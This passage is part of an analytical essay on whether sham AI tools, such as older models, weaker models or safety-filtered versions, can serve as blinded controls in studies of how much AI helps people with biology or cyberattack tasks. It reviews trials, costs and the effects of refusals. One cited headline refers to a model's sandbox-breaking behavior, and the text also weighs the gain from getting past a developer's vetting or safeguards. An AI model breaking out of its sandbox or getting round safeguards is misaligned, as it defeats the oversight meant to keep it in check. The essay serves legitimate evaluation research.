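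Participants averaged 604 milliseconds per response and got 90.1% of the letters right with the AI "active", compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% with it "inactive". Practice had a larger effect on speed, making them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first. Kloft and colleagues used participants' speed and errors to model how they reached decisions, and conclude that they took in information faster when they believed an AI was active.

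The 7-millisecond gain is a standardized effect of 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a simple comparison of each person's two averages across the 58 people analyzed. Kloft and colleagues could detect it because they modeled about 22,500 separate responses and assumed that the label had the same effect on everyone. If people differ in how they react to the label, the result is less certain than the analysis suggests.

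The effect also did not depend on whether participants later said they had believed in the AI. Of the 64 people in the full sample, 27 said they had believed in it fully, 27 partially and 10 not at all. The researchers asked only after revealing the deception, so some of the doubt may be hindsight, as with the CPAP patients who said they could have spotted the sham machine. Alternatively, the word "active" on the screen may have made people a little more alert, whatever they thought of the AI.

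The negative description had surprisingly little effect. Participants who read that the AI would make them perform worse still expected to do better with it. Kloft and colleagues repeated this part online with 90 people, measuring only expectations. About half of them had to answer questions about the negative description correctly before continuing. This group still expected to be somewhat faster and better overall with the AI, but no longer expected to get more answers right.

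If people expect any AI to help, openly labeling a tool as a sham may barely lower their expectations, and a study that adds such a tool would then understate the effect of belief. After participants read the label, researchers should ask what they expect from the tool rather than assume the label worked.

In more recent studies, sham AI has mostly changed participants' expectations but not their performance. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and had them click on targets under three descriptions: a normal mouse, one with "predictive AI" and one guided by a fake sensor under the left hand. They staged a small connection error during setup to make the story credible. Expected performance rose from 3.6 on a seven-point scale to about 5.6 with either AI description. A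 combined measure of speed and accuracy was between 5.5 and 5.6 bits per second for all three descriptions, and error rates were between 8% and 9%.

Many of the students nevertheless described the mouse with predictive AI as smoother or faster, and none suspected a deception even when asked directly. The study was small and could detect only medium-sized effects. Von Felten and colleagues also cite two related studies from 2025. Hsu and colleagues tested fake controls for a social media feed and found no placebo effect on how people rated it. Sridharan and colleagues studied AI-written dialogue in a game, which is closer to a chatbot. Players rated the story more highly when they believed that a person had written it, so believing that a system uses AI can lower its ratings as well as raise them.

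These results don't support a large effect of belief on performance, but the tasks left little room for one. By persisting, a person could gain at most 45 seconds in the word puzzles and a second and a half in the letter task. Confidence could matter far more over eight weeks of laboratory work. Kloft and colleagues describe an experiment closer to that situation, in which Villa and colleagues found that people with high expectations of a fake AI took greater risks.

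### A colonoscopy trial that hid a working AI

The closest precedent for a sham AI arm comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some of these are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the video live and marks possible polyps, usually with a box on the screen and a sound. An endoscopist who sees the boxes knows that the AI is on.

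Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, randomly assigned patients to a real detection system or a sham one. To keep endoscopists from knowing which was running, they put the output on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer reported the alerts. Patients were not told either. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 165 of 484 patients (34%) with the real system and in 132 of 478 (28%) with the sham, an odds ratio of 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79).

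For such a sham to be convincing, the observer has to make plausible reports, because staying silent procedure after procedure would reveal the sham. In open use, this group's software gave only about one persistent false alarm in every 13 procedures, so a sham that kept pointing at healthy tissue would seem quite different. An endoscopist can judge most alerts within seconds by looking at the spot. A good alert therefore both helps the endoscopist and gives a clue to which system is running, as a good answer from a chatbot does for its user.

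The same group had run an open trial in 2017 and 2018, comparing the AI with ordinary colonoscopy. Another open trial, *The single-monitor trial* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), overlapped with the blinded one and showed the alerts on the endoscopist's own screen. The share of patients with at least one adenoma found was as follows.

| Trial | Comparison group | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
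| Earlier open trial | 20.3% (no AI) | 29.1% | 8.8 points |
| Liu and colleagues, open | 20.9% (no AI) | 29.0% | 8.1 points |
| Wang and colleagues, blinded | 27.6% (sham) | 34.1% | 6.5 points |

Chance alone could explain the 2.3-point gap between the 8.8-point gain in the unblinded trial and the 6.5-point gain in the blinded one. Given the numbers of patients in the two trials, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to +10 points. Expectancy is also a plausible explanation. Endoscopists who knew that the AI was on may have searched harder so as not to be outdone by it, and blinding would remove that effect.

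Detection rates in the comparison groups also differ far more across the trials than the effects do. Endoscopists using the sham found adenomas in 27.6% of patients, almost as many as endoscopists using the real AI in the open trials. The blinded trial took place at a branch of the hospital, so its patients and doctors may have been different. The method could also have raised detection in both groups, because an endoscopist has good reason to look carefully when an observer beside him may point out something he has missed. If so, the sham group's results are a poor guide to ordinary colonoscopy.

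Having a person relay the alerts also changed the tool. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, the box appeared on the endoscopist's screen within a fraction of a second. In the blinded trial, a person had to notice each alert, decide what to say and say it while the camera kept moving. Nearly half of the polyps that the software spotted first in the Liu trial were at the edge of the picture, where they can easily slip out of view. The gain in the blinded trial may therefore have been smaller partly because the alerts reached the endoscopist later.

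The results of open trials differ by more than 2.3 points anyway. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with AI and 37.7% without. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 trials, estimates that three of the better-supported systems raise the detection rate by a factor of 1.15 to 1.26. The blinded trial's factor was 1.23, so its result is typical of the field. Blinding is rare, though. Every trial of detection software in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a 2026 review, was unblinded.

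Some evidence from the open trial by Liu and colleagues suggests that most of the benefit came from the software's help rather than extra effort by the endoscopists. Endoscopists found 0.48 adenomas per patient with the AI and 0.29 without it, a gain of 0.19. They also recorded which adenomas the software had marked before they noticed them, and these also came to 0.19 per patient. The match is partly luck, because the endoscopists themselves judged which adenomas the software had marked first, and they would have found some of those a moment later. Still, if extra effort had produced most of the gain, the endoscopists should have seen more of the additional adenomas before the software marked them.

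The blinded trial is strong evidence that the AI helps endoscopists who do not know they have it, but it cannot show how much knowing about the AI adds to the benefit. Measuring that would require randomly assigning patients at the same hospital to disclosed AI, hidden AI, a hidden sham or ordinary colonoscopy. Similarly, an uplift study needs its own open-access group rather than one from another trial.

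### An AI whose output looks like a person's

Hiding an AI is easier when it produces only a number. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* concerns ultrasound estimates of how much of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber leaves with each beat. Normally a sonographer, the technician who takes the scan, makes a first estimate and a cardiologist corrects it. In the trial, either the sonographer or an AI made the first estimate, and the cardiologist did not know which.

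Cardiologists changed the estimate by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of scans assessed by the AI and 27.2% of those assessed by a sonographer. They could not tell which estimates came from the AI (blinding index 0.088). The comparison did not need a sham because both the AI and the sonographers were meant to give accurate estimates. Without blinding, cardiologists who distrusted AI might have corrected its estimates more often, and those who trusted it too much might have let errors through.

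Cardiologists saw one estimate per scan and could not ask follow-up questions. Even a large difference in accuracy is hard to spot under those conditions, because each estimate is a plausible number. A chatbot user, by contrast, sees whole paragraphs and can ask for more.

### What counts as a placebo for a chatbot?

Researchers who test chatbots as health treatments face a problem similar to one in uplift studies. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a 2026 plan for a review that has yet to report results, Druart, Faria and colleagues argue that many trials compare an engaging chatbot with something dull, such as a page of health information. Any benefit might then come from the attention and conversation rather than the chatbot's advice. They suggest that a proper control may have to match the chatbot in time, appearance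 and interactivity. But a closer match increases the risk that the control contains some of the treatment, which would hide a real benefit, as residual help from a sham AI tool would in an uplift study.

Druart and colleagues plan to record what control each trial used, whether its researchers justified the choice, and who was blind to the assignment. They cite a list of 11 types of control for trials of health apps. Such a list is useful because the right control for a chatbot trial depends on which ingredient the researchers want to test.

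A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI shows how easily people can disagree about what counts as a placebo. Participants had personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with a chatbot, and the researchers measured outcomes such as loneliness. A waiting list would not have served as a placebo, because it could not separate the effect of personal conversation from that of talking to a chatbot at all. The analysis used the open-ended group as its reference, but people in that group could also talk about personal matters, so they received some of the treatment. The impersonal group seems a cleaner placebo for testing the effect of intimacy, but it is not a placebo for testing whether chatbots in general make people lonelier, since everyone in it used one.

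*Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on the effects of personalizing language models over time, also gave its control participants a chatbot. Its standing instructions were to be helpful and specific, keep replies short, build on what the user said and avoid emojis. A control like this can give both groups the experience of talking to a capable AI, so that only the personalization differs. It would be useless for measuring how much a chatbot helps, because the control participants get a helpful chatbot too.

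A misuse study might test everything a new model adds to web search, only what it adds to the AI people already have, or something narrower, such as its specialist knowledge of biology. Researchers have to decide which of these they are testing before they can say how much help a sham should give. A sham that explains basic terms and helps plan the week contains too much of the treatment if the study is about AI in general, but that help belongs in the control if the study is about specialist knowledge.

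### Could a person relay a chatbot's answers?

The colonoscopy trial suggests a way to hide which model a participant has. The participant would send each question to a human operator, who would put it to the new model or the sham and send back the answer. Researchers already use hidden operators in "Wizard of Oz" experiments, though there the operator secretly plays the part of an intelligent machine instead of relaying messages to and from a real one.

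A relay would hide the model's name, its speed and the look of its interface, and operators could put the answers into a common format. Participants who got a poor answer could also suppose that the operator had misunderstood the question. This would protect the blind, but it would also make participants less confident in good answers.

However, software can do much of this without a person. A single chat window can connect to either model, strip out unusual formatting and delay fast replies so that both models take equally long. The colonoscopy researchers needed a person because the alerts had to reach a doctor who was watching another screen and whose hands were busy, whereas a chatbot's answers already arrive as text. Neither a person nor software can hide the quality of the advice without changing what the experiment tests.

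A human operator who knows some biology might also clarify a vague question or quietly correct an error, which would help people with the sham more than people with the new model. An operator who knows no biology might garble the details. Copying every message word for word avoids both problems, but software could do nearly all of that job. The operator would also soon notice which model gave better answers and could reveal it through tone, so operators should have no contact with participants outside the written messages.

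If each participant sent 20 messages a day and an operator took two minutes to relay each question and its answer, relaying would take about 51 hours a day for 77 people, the number with AI access in the wet-lab trial of Hong and colleagues. A sham group of the same size would double that time. In a study of dangerous tasks, using operators would also expose more people to sensitive answers.

The loss of realism seems worse than the expense. Chatbots are useful largely because it is easy to ask another question. People can ask something foolish, send a photograph of a failed experiment or argue with an answer at midnight without anyone judging them. With an operator reading every message, participants would probably ask less and wait longer. Someone planning harm would have even more reason to value privacy. The study would then measure something like having a human research assistant who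 replies slowly, and it would probably understate the help that direct access gives.

In a relay, participants see only the operator's replies, so researchers could give some operators the new model and others only web search, and present both to participants as the same research service. Kloft and colleagues recommend not mentioning AI where possible, to avoid raising expectations, and participants here would not need to know that any operator was using it. Everyone would believe the same thing about their help, without researchers needing a weakened chatbot. But the operators would be doing the searching, so the comparison would depend on their skill and would no longer show how participants manage with the web on their own.

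A simpler design would replace the conversation with a written guide. Researchers could have the new model and the sham each write a guide to the task in advance, edit the guides to the same length and format, and give each participant one. A beginner would find it hard to tell which model had written a guide, much as the cardiologists could not tell whose estimate they were correcting. This design would test whether the new model writes better instructions, but it would not measure what participants gain from asking follow-up questions when an experiment goes wrong, which may be a large part of how an AI model helps a novice.

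## Can an older or weaker model serve as the sham?

An older chatbot is the easiest sham AI tool to obtain. It already exists and can hold a normal conversation, and researchers don't have to tamper with its answers. But it also helps people with the task, often a lot.

### A trial with two generations of model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a small trial in which one group used an older model. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defense, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. They did no laboratory work. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point rubric and checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

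Six people had only the internet, and ten had Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. Twelve had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, without its safeguards. In five further runs, Mythos Preview did the task by itself.

Protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic shows the internet-only group's result only in a chart. That group earned about 37% of the rubric's points, compared with about 64% for the Mythos Preview group. In its earlier card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the model's users averaged 52%.

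Anthropic does not present the Opus 4.6 group as a sham. Its benchmark for a notable result was an average below 1.8 critical failures among people using the new model, which requires no comparison group. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned people to groups at random or whether they knew which model they had. It labels only the Mythos Preview groups "helpful-only", so the Opus 4.6 users may have had the ordinary version, in which case refusals could account for part of the gap.

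The two model groups probably didn't take part at the same time either. The card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, already gives the same average of 6.6 failures, so Anthropic seems to have reused that group. This saves money. It also happens to mean that those biologists had no reason to feel they had been given an old model, since Opus 4.6 was the newest Claude model when they used it. However, the biologists weren't randomly assigned to a model, so the groups may have differed in skill. Graders may also have been stricter on one occasion than on the other.

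Anthropic's successive trials of this task show how misleading such comparisons can be.

| Model | Days to finish | Average critical failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 | 64% |

People using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using the older Opus 4.5, who had an extra day. Among the three Opus models, failures fell with each added day, regardless of which model was newer. The time allowed could explain this whole pattern, and Anthropic mentions it as a possible cause. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is cleaner because both groups had three days.

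Anthropic's later cards do not describe any group that was given an older model. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic ran a chemistry trial that compared seven people who had the model with three who had only the internet. For Mythos 5.1, it relied on experts who probed the model and rated how much it helped. Anthropic reports that biology experts who had evaluated both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5. Such ratings depend on the experts' memories of an earlier test and, if they know which model they are using, on their expectations of a newer one.

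For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic compared models using graders' estimates of how long participants' work would have taken to reproduce without the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results as 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Graders of an earlier exercise with Mythos 5, on a different task, had given an average estimate of 72.5 days. Mythos 5 surely did not help people five times as much as its successor, so these estimates mean little outside the exercise that produced them.

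In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. A group given an older model would have tested that belief.

### An older model is a low dose

Drug researchers sometimes give the comparison group a low dose of the drug when patients would easily notice an inert pill. The dose is meant to feel like treatment without doing much. An older model works the same way because it is a real AI model and behaves like one.

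The cost is that the comparison leaves out the old model's residual help. Anthropic's virology scores give a rough illustration:

64 − 37 = (64 − 52) + (52 − 37), or 27 = 12 + 15.

If the three groups were comparable, Mythos Preview raised scores by 27 points over the internet alone. A study that compared it only with Opus 4.6 would have found a gain of 12 points, less than half of the full effect. The groups were small and perhaps not randomly assigned, so the exact figures are uncertain, but using any older model that helps at all as the sham will understate how much the newer model helps.

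A new model can show no significant advantage over an older one even when it helps people much more than the internet alone. For another trial in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic split 20 molecular biologists with PhDs into a group with the model and an internet-only group, and gave them up to 20 hours to write reports on novel biological workflows. The model group scored about twice as high as the control group, but there was no significant difference between people using Opus 4.6 and people using Opus 4.5. Finding no difference in a trial that compares a new model only with an older one is therefore not evidence that the new model is safe, because both may give substantial help.

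Using an older model as the sham should reduce the help participants get, but neither a model's age nor its general strength reliably predicts how much it helps with a particular task. Experts average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions, many with images. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%, so going back one version would have changed almost nothing. Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic's cheaper line of models, scored 39.7%, still well above the experts.

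A researcher who picks a developer's weaker model as the sham could choose one that does better on the task than the stronger model. On an automated test of planning a long virology task, the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, ahead of Opus 4.5 (0.845) and Opus 4.6 (0.79). Mythos 5 later scored only 0.77, which Anthropic attributes to shorter answers that skip small steps the rubric rewards.

### How many people the comparison needs

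A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed to compare two equal groups is

n per group ≈ 16 × (SD ÷ difference)²,

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. The 16 comes from the usual requirements of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which give 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7.

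Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points and the new model adds 20 points to what people achieve with the web alone. A trial needs 16 people per group to detect that gain. If an older model used as the sham adds 10 points, the difference between the groups falls to 10, and the trial needs 64 people per group.

Three equal groups of 64 make a study of 192 people, six times the 32 needed for a simple comparison with the internet. The wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues cost about $12,400 per participant, so at that rate the study would cost about $2.4 million.

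The groups need not be equal, however. With 64 people on each model, an internet-only group of about nine would be enough to detect the 20-point total, which reduces the study to 137 people. But nine would be too few to detect the older model's 10-point advantage over the web, because the study could reliably detect that advantage only if it were about 20 points.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic's virology trial was far too small to compare its two models. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, groups of 10 and 12 people would be enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 24 points. Detecting the observed difference of 12 points would take about 44 people per group. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview users did significantly better than the internet-only group, but says only that they did better "on average" than Opus 4.6 users. With so few people, that is weak evidence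 for or against a real difference between the models.

Researchers could also have everyone use both models, on two tasks of equal difficulty. This removes much of the variation between people. If participants' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the study would need about 32 people in total to detect the 10-point difference, compared with 128 in two separate groups. But participants could compare the models directly, as patients in the CPAP trial compared their two machines. People who used the better model first might also apply what they learned from it to the second task.

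### Do people do better with better models?

An older model is a low dose only if people do worse with it than with a newer one, and a medical experiment suggests this isn't guaranteed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of three AI models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which was mostly a search engine. Participants read one or two descriptions of a medical problem, chose a course of action from five options, and named the conditions that might be responsible.

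Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all available in 2024, in the same chat interface. Participants given a model did not know which one they had, but the control group necessarily knew that they had no AI. A trial with a sham AI tool and an internet-only control would have the same layout, though Bean and colleagues chose their models to represent different types, not different strengths.

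| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | n/a |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | n/a |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | n/a |
| Relevant conditions participants named, on average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

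Without users, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. With 600 responses per group, the experiment was probably large enough to detect a difference half that size between the two models' users. But participants overall chose correctly only about 43% of the time, and none of the three model groups differed significantly from the control group. All three did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions.

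The models' ranking also changed once people used them. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition to its users most often, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Transcripts showed people leaving out important symptoms, and many did not use a correct suggestion when the model made one.

Researchers therefore can't tell how weak a sham is from its exam results, and tests with simulated users are not much better. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, and the simulated patients' success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to real people's success. A team that wants to use an older model as a sham would have to try it on a small group of people first.

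The experiment also shows that hiding a model's name does not equalize people's confidence. GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend AI models for medical questions, while users of the other two models did not differ significantly from the control group. Command R+ users were less confident in their own answers than the control group.

The results of Anthropic's virology trial look different from those of the medical study. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists using it (4.3), and both did better than people with Opus 4.6. A model can write a protocol almost entirely by itself, so a user with 16 hours can hand in much of the model's work. The medical participants had to describe a problem well enough to get good advice and then choose among several suggestions.

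A novice in a laboratory has the same difficulties and must also carry out the advice by hand, so a stronger model may add less than its test scores suggest. It could even lead some people to stop checking its answers because they are usually right. An older model is therefore a more predictable low dose in studies of written plans than in studies of practical work.

### The baseline keeps moving

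An older model may already be dangerous. Anthropic applied its protections against the misuse of known chemical and biological weapons to Mythos 5, as it had to many earlier models. On an updated version of the virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.55, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Using Opus 5 as a sham for Mythos 5.1 would therefore give the comparison group almost as much virology knowledge as the treatment group. If researchers removed the older model's safeguards to match the new one, the sham could also expose more participants to sensitive answers.

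An older model may also be what a real attacker would use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one way this can happen with Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. When Fable blocks a biology request, Anthropic returns an answer from Opus 5, a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Someone frustrated by the fallback could also turn to an older model whose weights, the files needed to run it, are free to download.

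An older model's help does not belong in the baseline if researchers want to know how much AI as a whole helps an attacker. Anthropic measures biological uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much less capable. An internet-only group approximates those conditions, but this setup is increasingly artificial because search engines now show AI summaries, which the wet-lab trial had to block.

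If the question is what releasing one more model would add, the older model's help does belong in the baseline, because an attacker would otherwise use that model. The older model is then an ordinary comparator, and there is less reason to disguise it, since a real attacker would know which model he had and any discouragement this caused would be part of his situation. He would also have the public version, with its refusals, so using a helpful-only version would make the baseline too strong.

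Comparing each release only with the previous one can miss a large overall gain, because small gains add up. Suppose that five successive models each add 6 points. Together they add 30, but with a standard deviation of 20, a trial would need about 178 people per group to detect any one step. Five smaller trials could therefore each find no significant difference. In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic warns of a similar problem with one of its automated biology tests, a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes could hide the crossing of an important threshold.

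Comparing releases between companies has the same problem. If each developer measures its new model against the best one its rivals have already released, every release raises the baseline for the next, and none may look dangerous by itself.

Researchers could prevent this with a fixed reference point, either an internet-only group in every trial or the same old model as the comparator year after year. A model with downloadable weights suits the second option because no company can alter or withdraw the researchers' copy. Its help would stay constant, whereas a comparator always one generation behind would keep getting stronger. But participants would recognize the old model more easily as newer chatbots improve, so it would work better as a reference point than as a sham.

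## Can a safety-filtered version of the same model serve as the sham?

An older model may differ from a newer one in style, speed and general ability, as well as in the help a study wants to measure. A safety-filtered version of the new model avoids most of these differences, because a developer can run the same model with and without safeguards, and the two versions behave alike except where the safeguards act. Anthropic offers such a pair, with Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organizations. On a test in which AI agents carry out scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

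A filtered sham would also expose fewer participants to sensitive answers than an older model without safeguards would. But it gives full help with every request the filter lets through, and users can often tell when the filter has acted.

### What the user sees

The most familiar filter is a refusal, in which the model or a separate program that screens requests declines to answer. This removes the help with that request but also gives participants an immediate clue about which version they have.

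A model can instead give a safe partial answer, for example by explaining a general principle and leaving out the working details. OpenAI began training its models to do this with GPT-5 in 2025 and calls this "safe completions". A novice may not notice the omission, but the general explanation may be much of what they needed.

With a fallback, a less capable model answers the flagged request. The user gets a proper answer, and a notice about the switch if the developer chooses to show one. For that request, the sham is an older or weaker model, and it still gives the user whatever help that model can provide.

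Finally, a model may lack the knowledge needed to answer. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge after training (unlearning). Unlike a deliberately degraded model, such a model has no better answer to withhold. Users see no message that anything is missing, so this type of filter looks the most promising for a sham, provided the model is otherwise normal.

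### Can training remove knowledge and leave the rest intact?

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train language models that knew biology but not medicine, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier labeled the medical words and word fragments in the training text, and the models did not learn to predict them. The largest model trained this way scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It showed no noticeable loss on questions about biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects.

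*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a similar result for knowledge about biological threats. Filtering the training data reduced models to chance on one type of test and had only minor effects on general ability. Circuit-breaking, a method that developers apply after the main training, did about as well.

An uplift study could use the cheaper method of removing knowledge after the model has been trained. The usual objection is that a little further training can restore the knowledge, and Rathi and Radford note that current unlearning methods fail after just a few steps. This is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download, but participants in an uplift study would use the model through a chat window and couldn't retrain it.

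Whether participants would find such a model normal is less certain. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered model common health questions, another AI model rated its answers about four times less coherent and relevant than an unfiltered model's, and ten times less correct. Novices will notice incoherence even if they miss errors. The filtered model had only 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A much larger one might write more fluently about the filtered subjects, but its answers might also mislead people.

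The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Training a sham to refuse would hide its incoherent answers, but participants would see the refusals.

A sham also needs an otherwise identical unfiltered model for comparison. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, was trained without those of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals and plants). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without this filtering. Training a second frontier model just for comparison would cost far more than any uplift study. Unlearning avoids this cost because developers can apply it to a copy of a finished model. Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Claude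 Opus 4.7, a commercial model, according to a headline carried by ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*.

Even a perfect filter of this type removes only a small part of the help. A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses can still explain how to keep cells alive, suggest why an experiment failed or plan a week's work. Participants can also find a paper on the web and ask the model to explain it.

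### What the comparison measures

Suppose that people with only the internet score 40 on average, people with the filtered model 52, and people with the unfiltered model 60. Then

60 − 40 = (60 − 52) + (52 − 40), or 20 = 8 + 12.

The 8 points are the effect of removing the safeguards, if both AI groups believe the same thing about their tool. The 12 points are the effect of having the guarded model instead of the web alone, including any expectancy effect.

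In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring uplift against conventional tools. By that standard, uplift is 20 points with the unfiltered model and 12 points with the filtered one. A study that used the filtered model as its only control would report only the 8-point difference between the two.

The 8 points still matter for policy because they estimate how much the safeguards achieve against people like those in the study. They also indicate what a thief would gain by stealing the unguarded model instead of using the public one, or what a malicious person would gain by getting past the vetting for a restricted version. Both estimates would help a developer decide how much to spend on security and how widely to open a trusted-access program.

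As with an older model, a small difference between the two versions means little without an internet-only group. If the internet-only, filtered and unfiltered groups score 40, 40 and 42, AI barely helps anyone. If they score 40, 58 and 60, the difference between the versions is still 2 points, but the safeguards block almost none of the help, so a developer should react very differently.

People can also lose so much time to refusals that they do worse than with the web alone. If the web-only group scored 40, the unfiltered group 60 and the filtered group 37, the difference between the two versions would be 23 points, more than the 20 points the unfiltered model adds over the web alone.

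With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting the 8-point difference would take about 100 people per group.

### How much guarded models have helped people

The early trials found little benefit from AI with or without safeguards. In January 2024, the research institute RAND published a study in which small teams planned an imaginary biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots with its ordinary safeguards. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were.

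The same month, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. The biologists in the AI group used a research-only version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Their answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than those of biologists with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant.

RAND's result is weak evidence that guarded chatbots make good shams, because an unguarded model did not clearly help people either. It is more likely that the models of 2023 had little to offer, or that the trials were too small to detect a benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize evaluations by OpenAI and other developers for having too few participants, among other problems.

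*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger RAND trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. In it, 157 people attempted hacking challenges on simulated targets. About half could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rest had no AI. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of these people needed three or more follow-ups. If the groups were equal, about 39 people met a refusal and 16 of them needed at least three follow-ups.

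The other half of the AI group worked on explicitly offensive tasks without meeting any refusal. If these models had served as a sham, some participants would in effect have had an unguarded assistant, while others would have spent time arguing with theirs. Aguirre and colleagues say the refusals made participants less efficient, but the trial could not measure by how much because it had no group with unguarded models.

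In most comparisons, AI access made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed the full challenges. On the easiest challenge, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among more technical participants. Novices gained most on the early questions. Aguirre and colleagues attribute this pattern to some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on, both of which a safety-filtered model can provide without answering any dangerous questions.

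These results went out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Using publicly available models from early 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with little human guidance. A participant given this tool as a "sham" could have used it to solve every challenge in the experiment.

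One of those models, Opus 4.6, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. Newer models have such safeguards, which can be very strict. Anthropic tested Fable 5 without trying to get round its safeguards and found that it made no progress on offensive cyber tasks when flagged requests were blocked without a fallback. A safety-filtered model can therefore give a participant anything from a complete solution to no direct help, depending on the filter and the task.

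The best evidence for biology comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which compared novices who had several leading models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked at computers, answering hard biology questions or doing longer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

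Most or all of these models were ordinary public versions with safeguards. If researchers had used them as shams for an unguarded model, the comparison would have left out a more than threefold increase in accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure comes from automated coding of what participants wrote about their work, and the questions they answered did not mention safeguards. Someone who met a refusal but thought it unimportant might not have mentioned it. The coding also seems unreliable, since it found signs of model refusals for 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of those in the control condition, who were not supposed to be using models.

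Participants could also switch to another model when one refused. In a study with a single sham, they could not do this, so the filter would probably have a larger effect.

The safeguards took effect on at least one task. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models without human participants on a long virology task, two refused most or all of it. This was also the only task set on which people with AI did no better than the control group (0.53 against 0.58). Refusals may have contributed, but participants had also received the key scientific paper, so they had less need for a model to find it.

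Zhang and colleagues did not blind their participants, saying that "no placebo for LLM treatment exists". Their results are a good reason not to expect an ordinary chatbot with safeguards to work as one.

### Is a filtered model inert enough?

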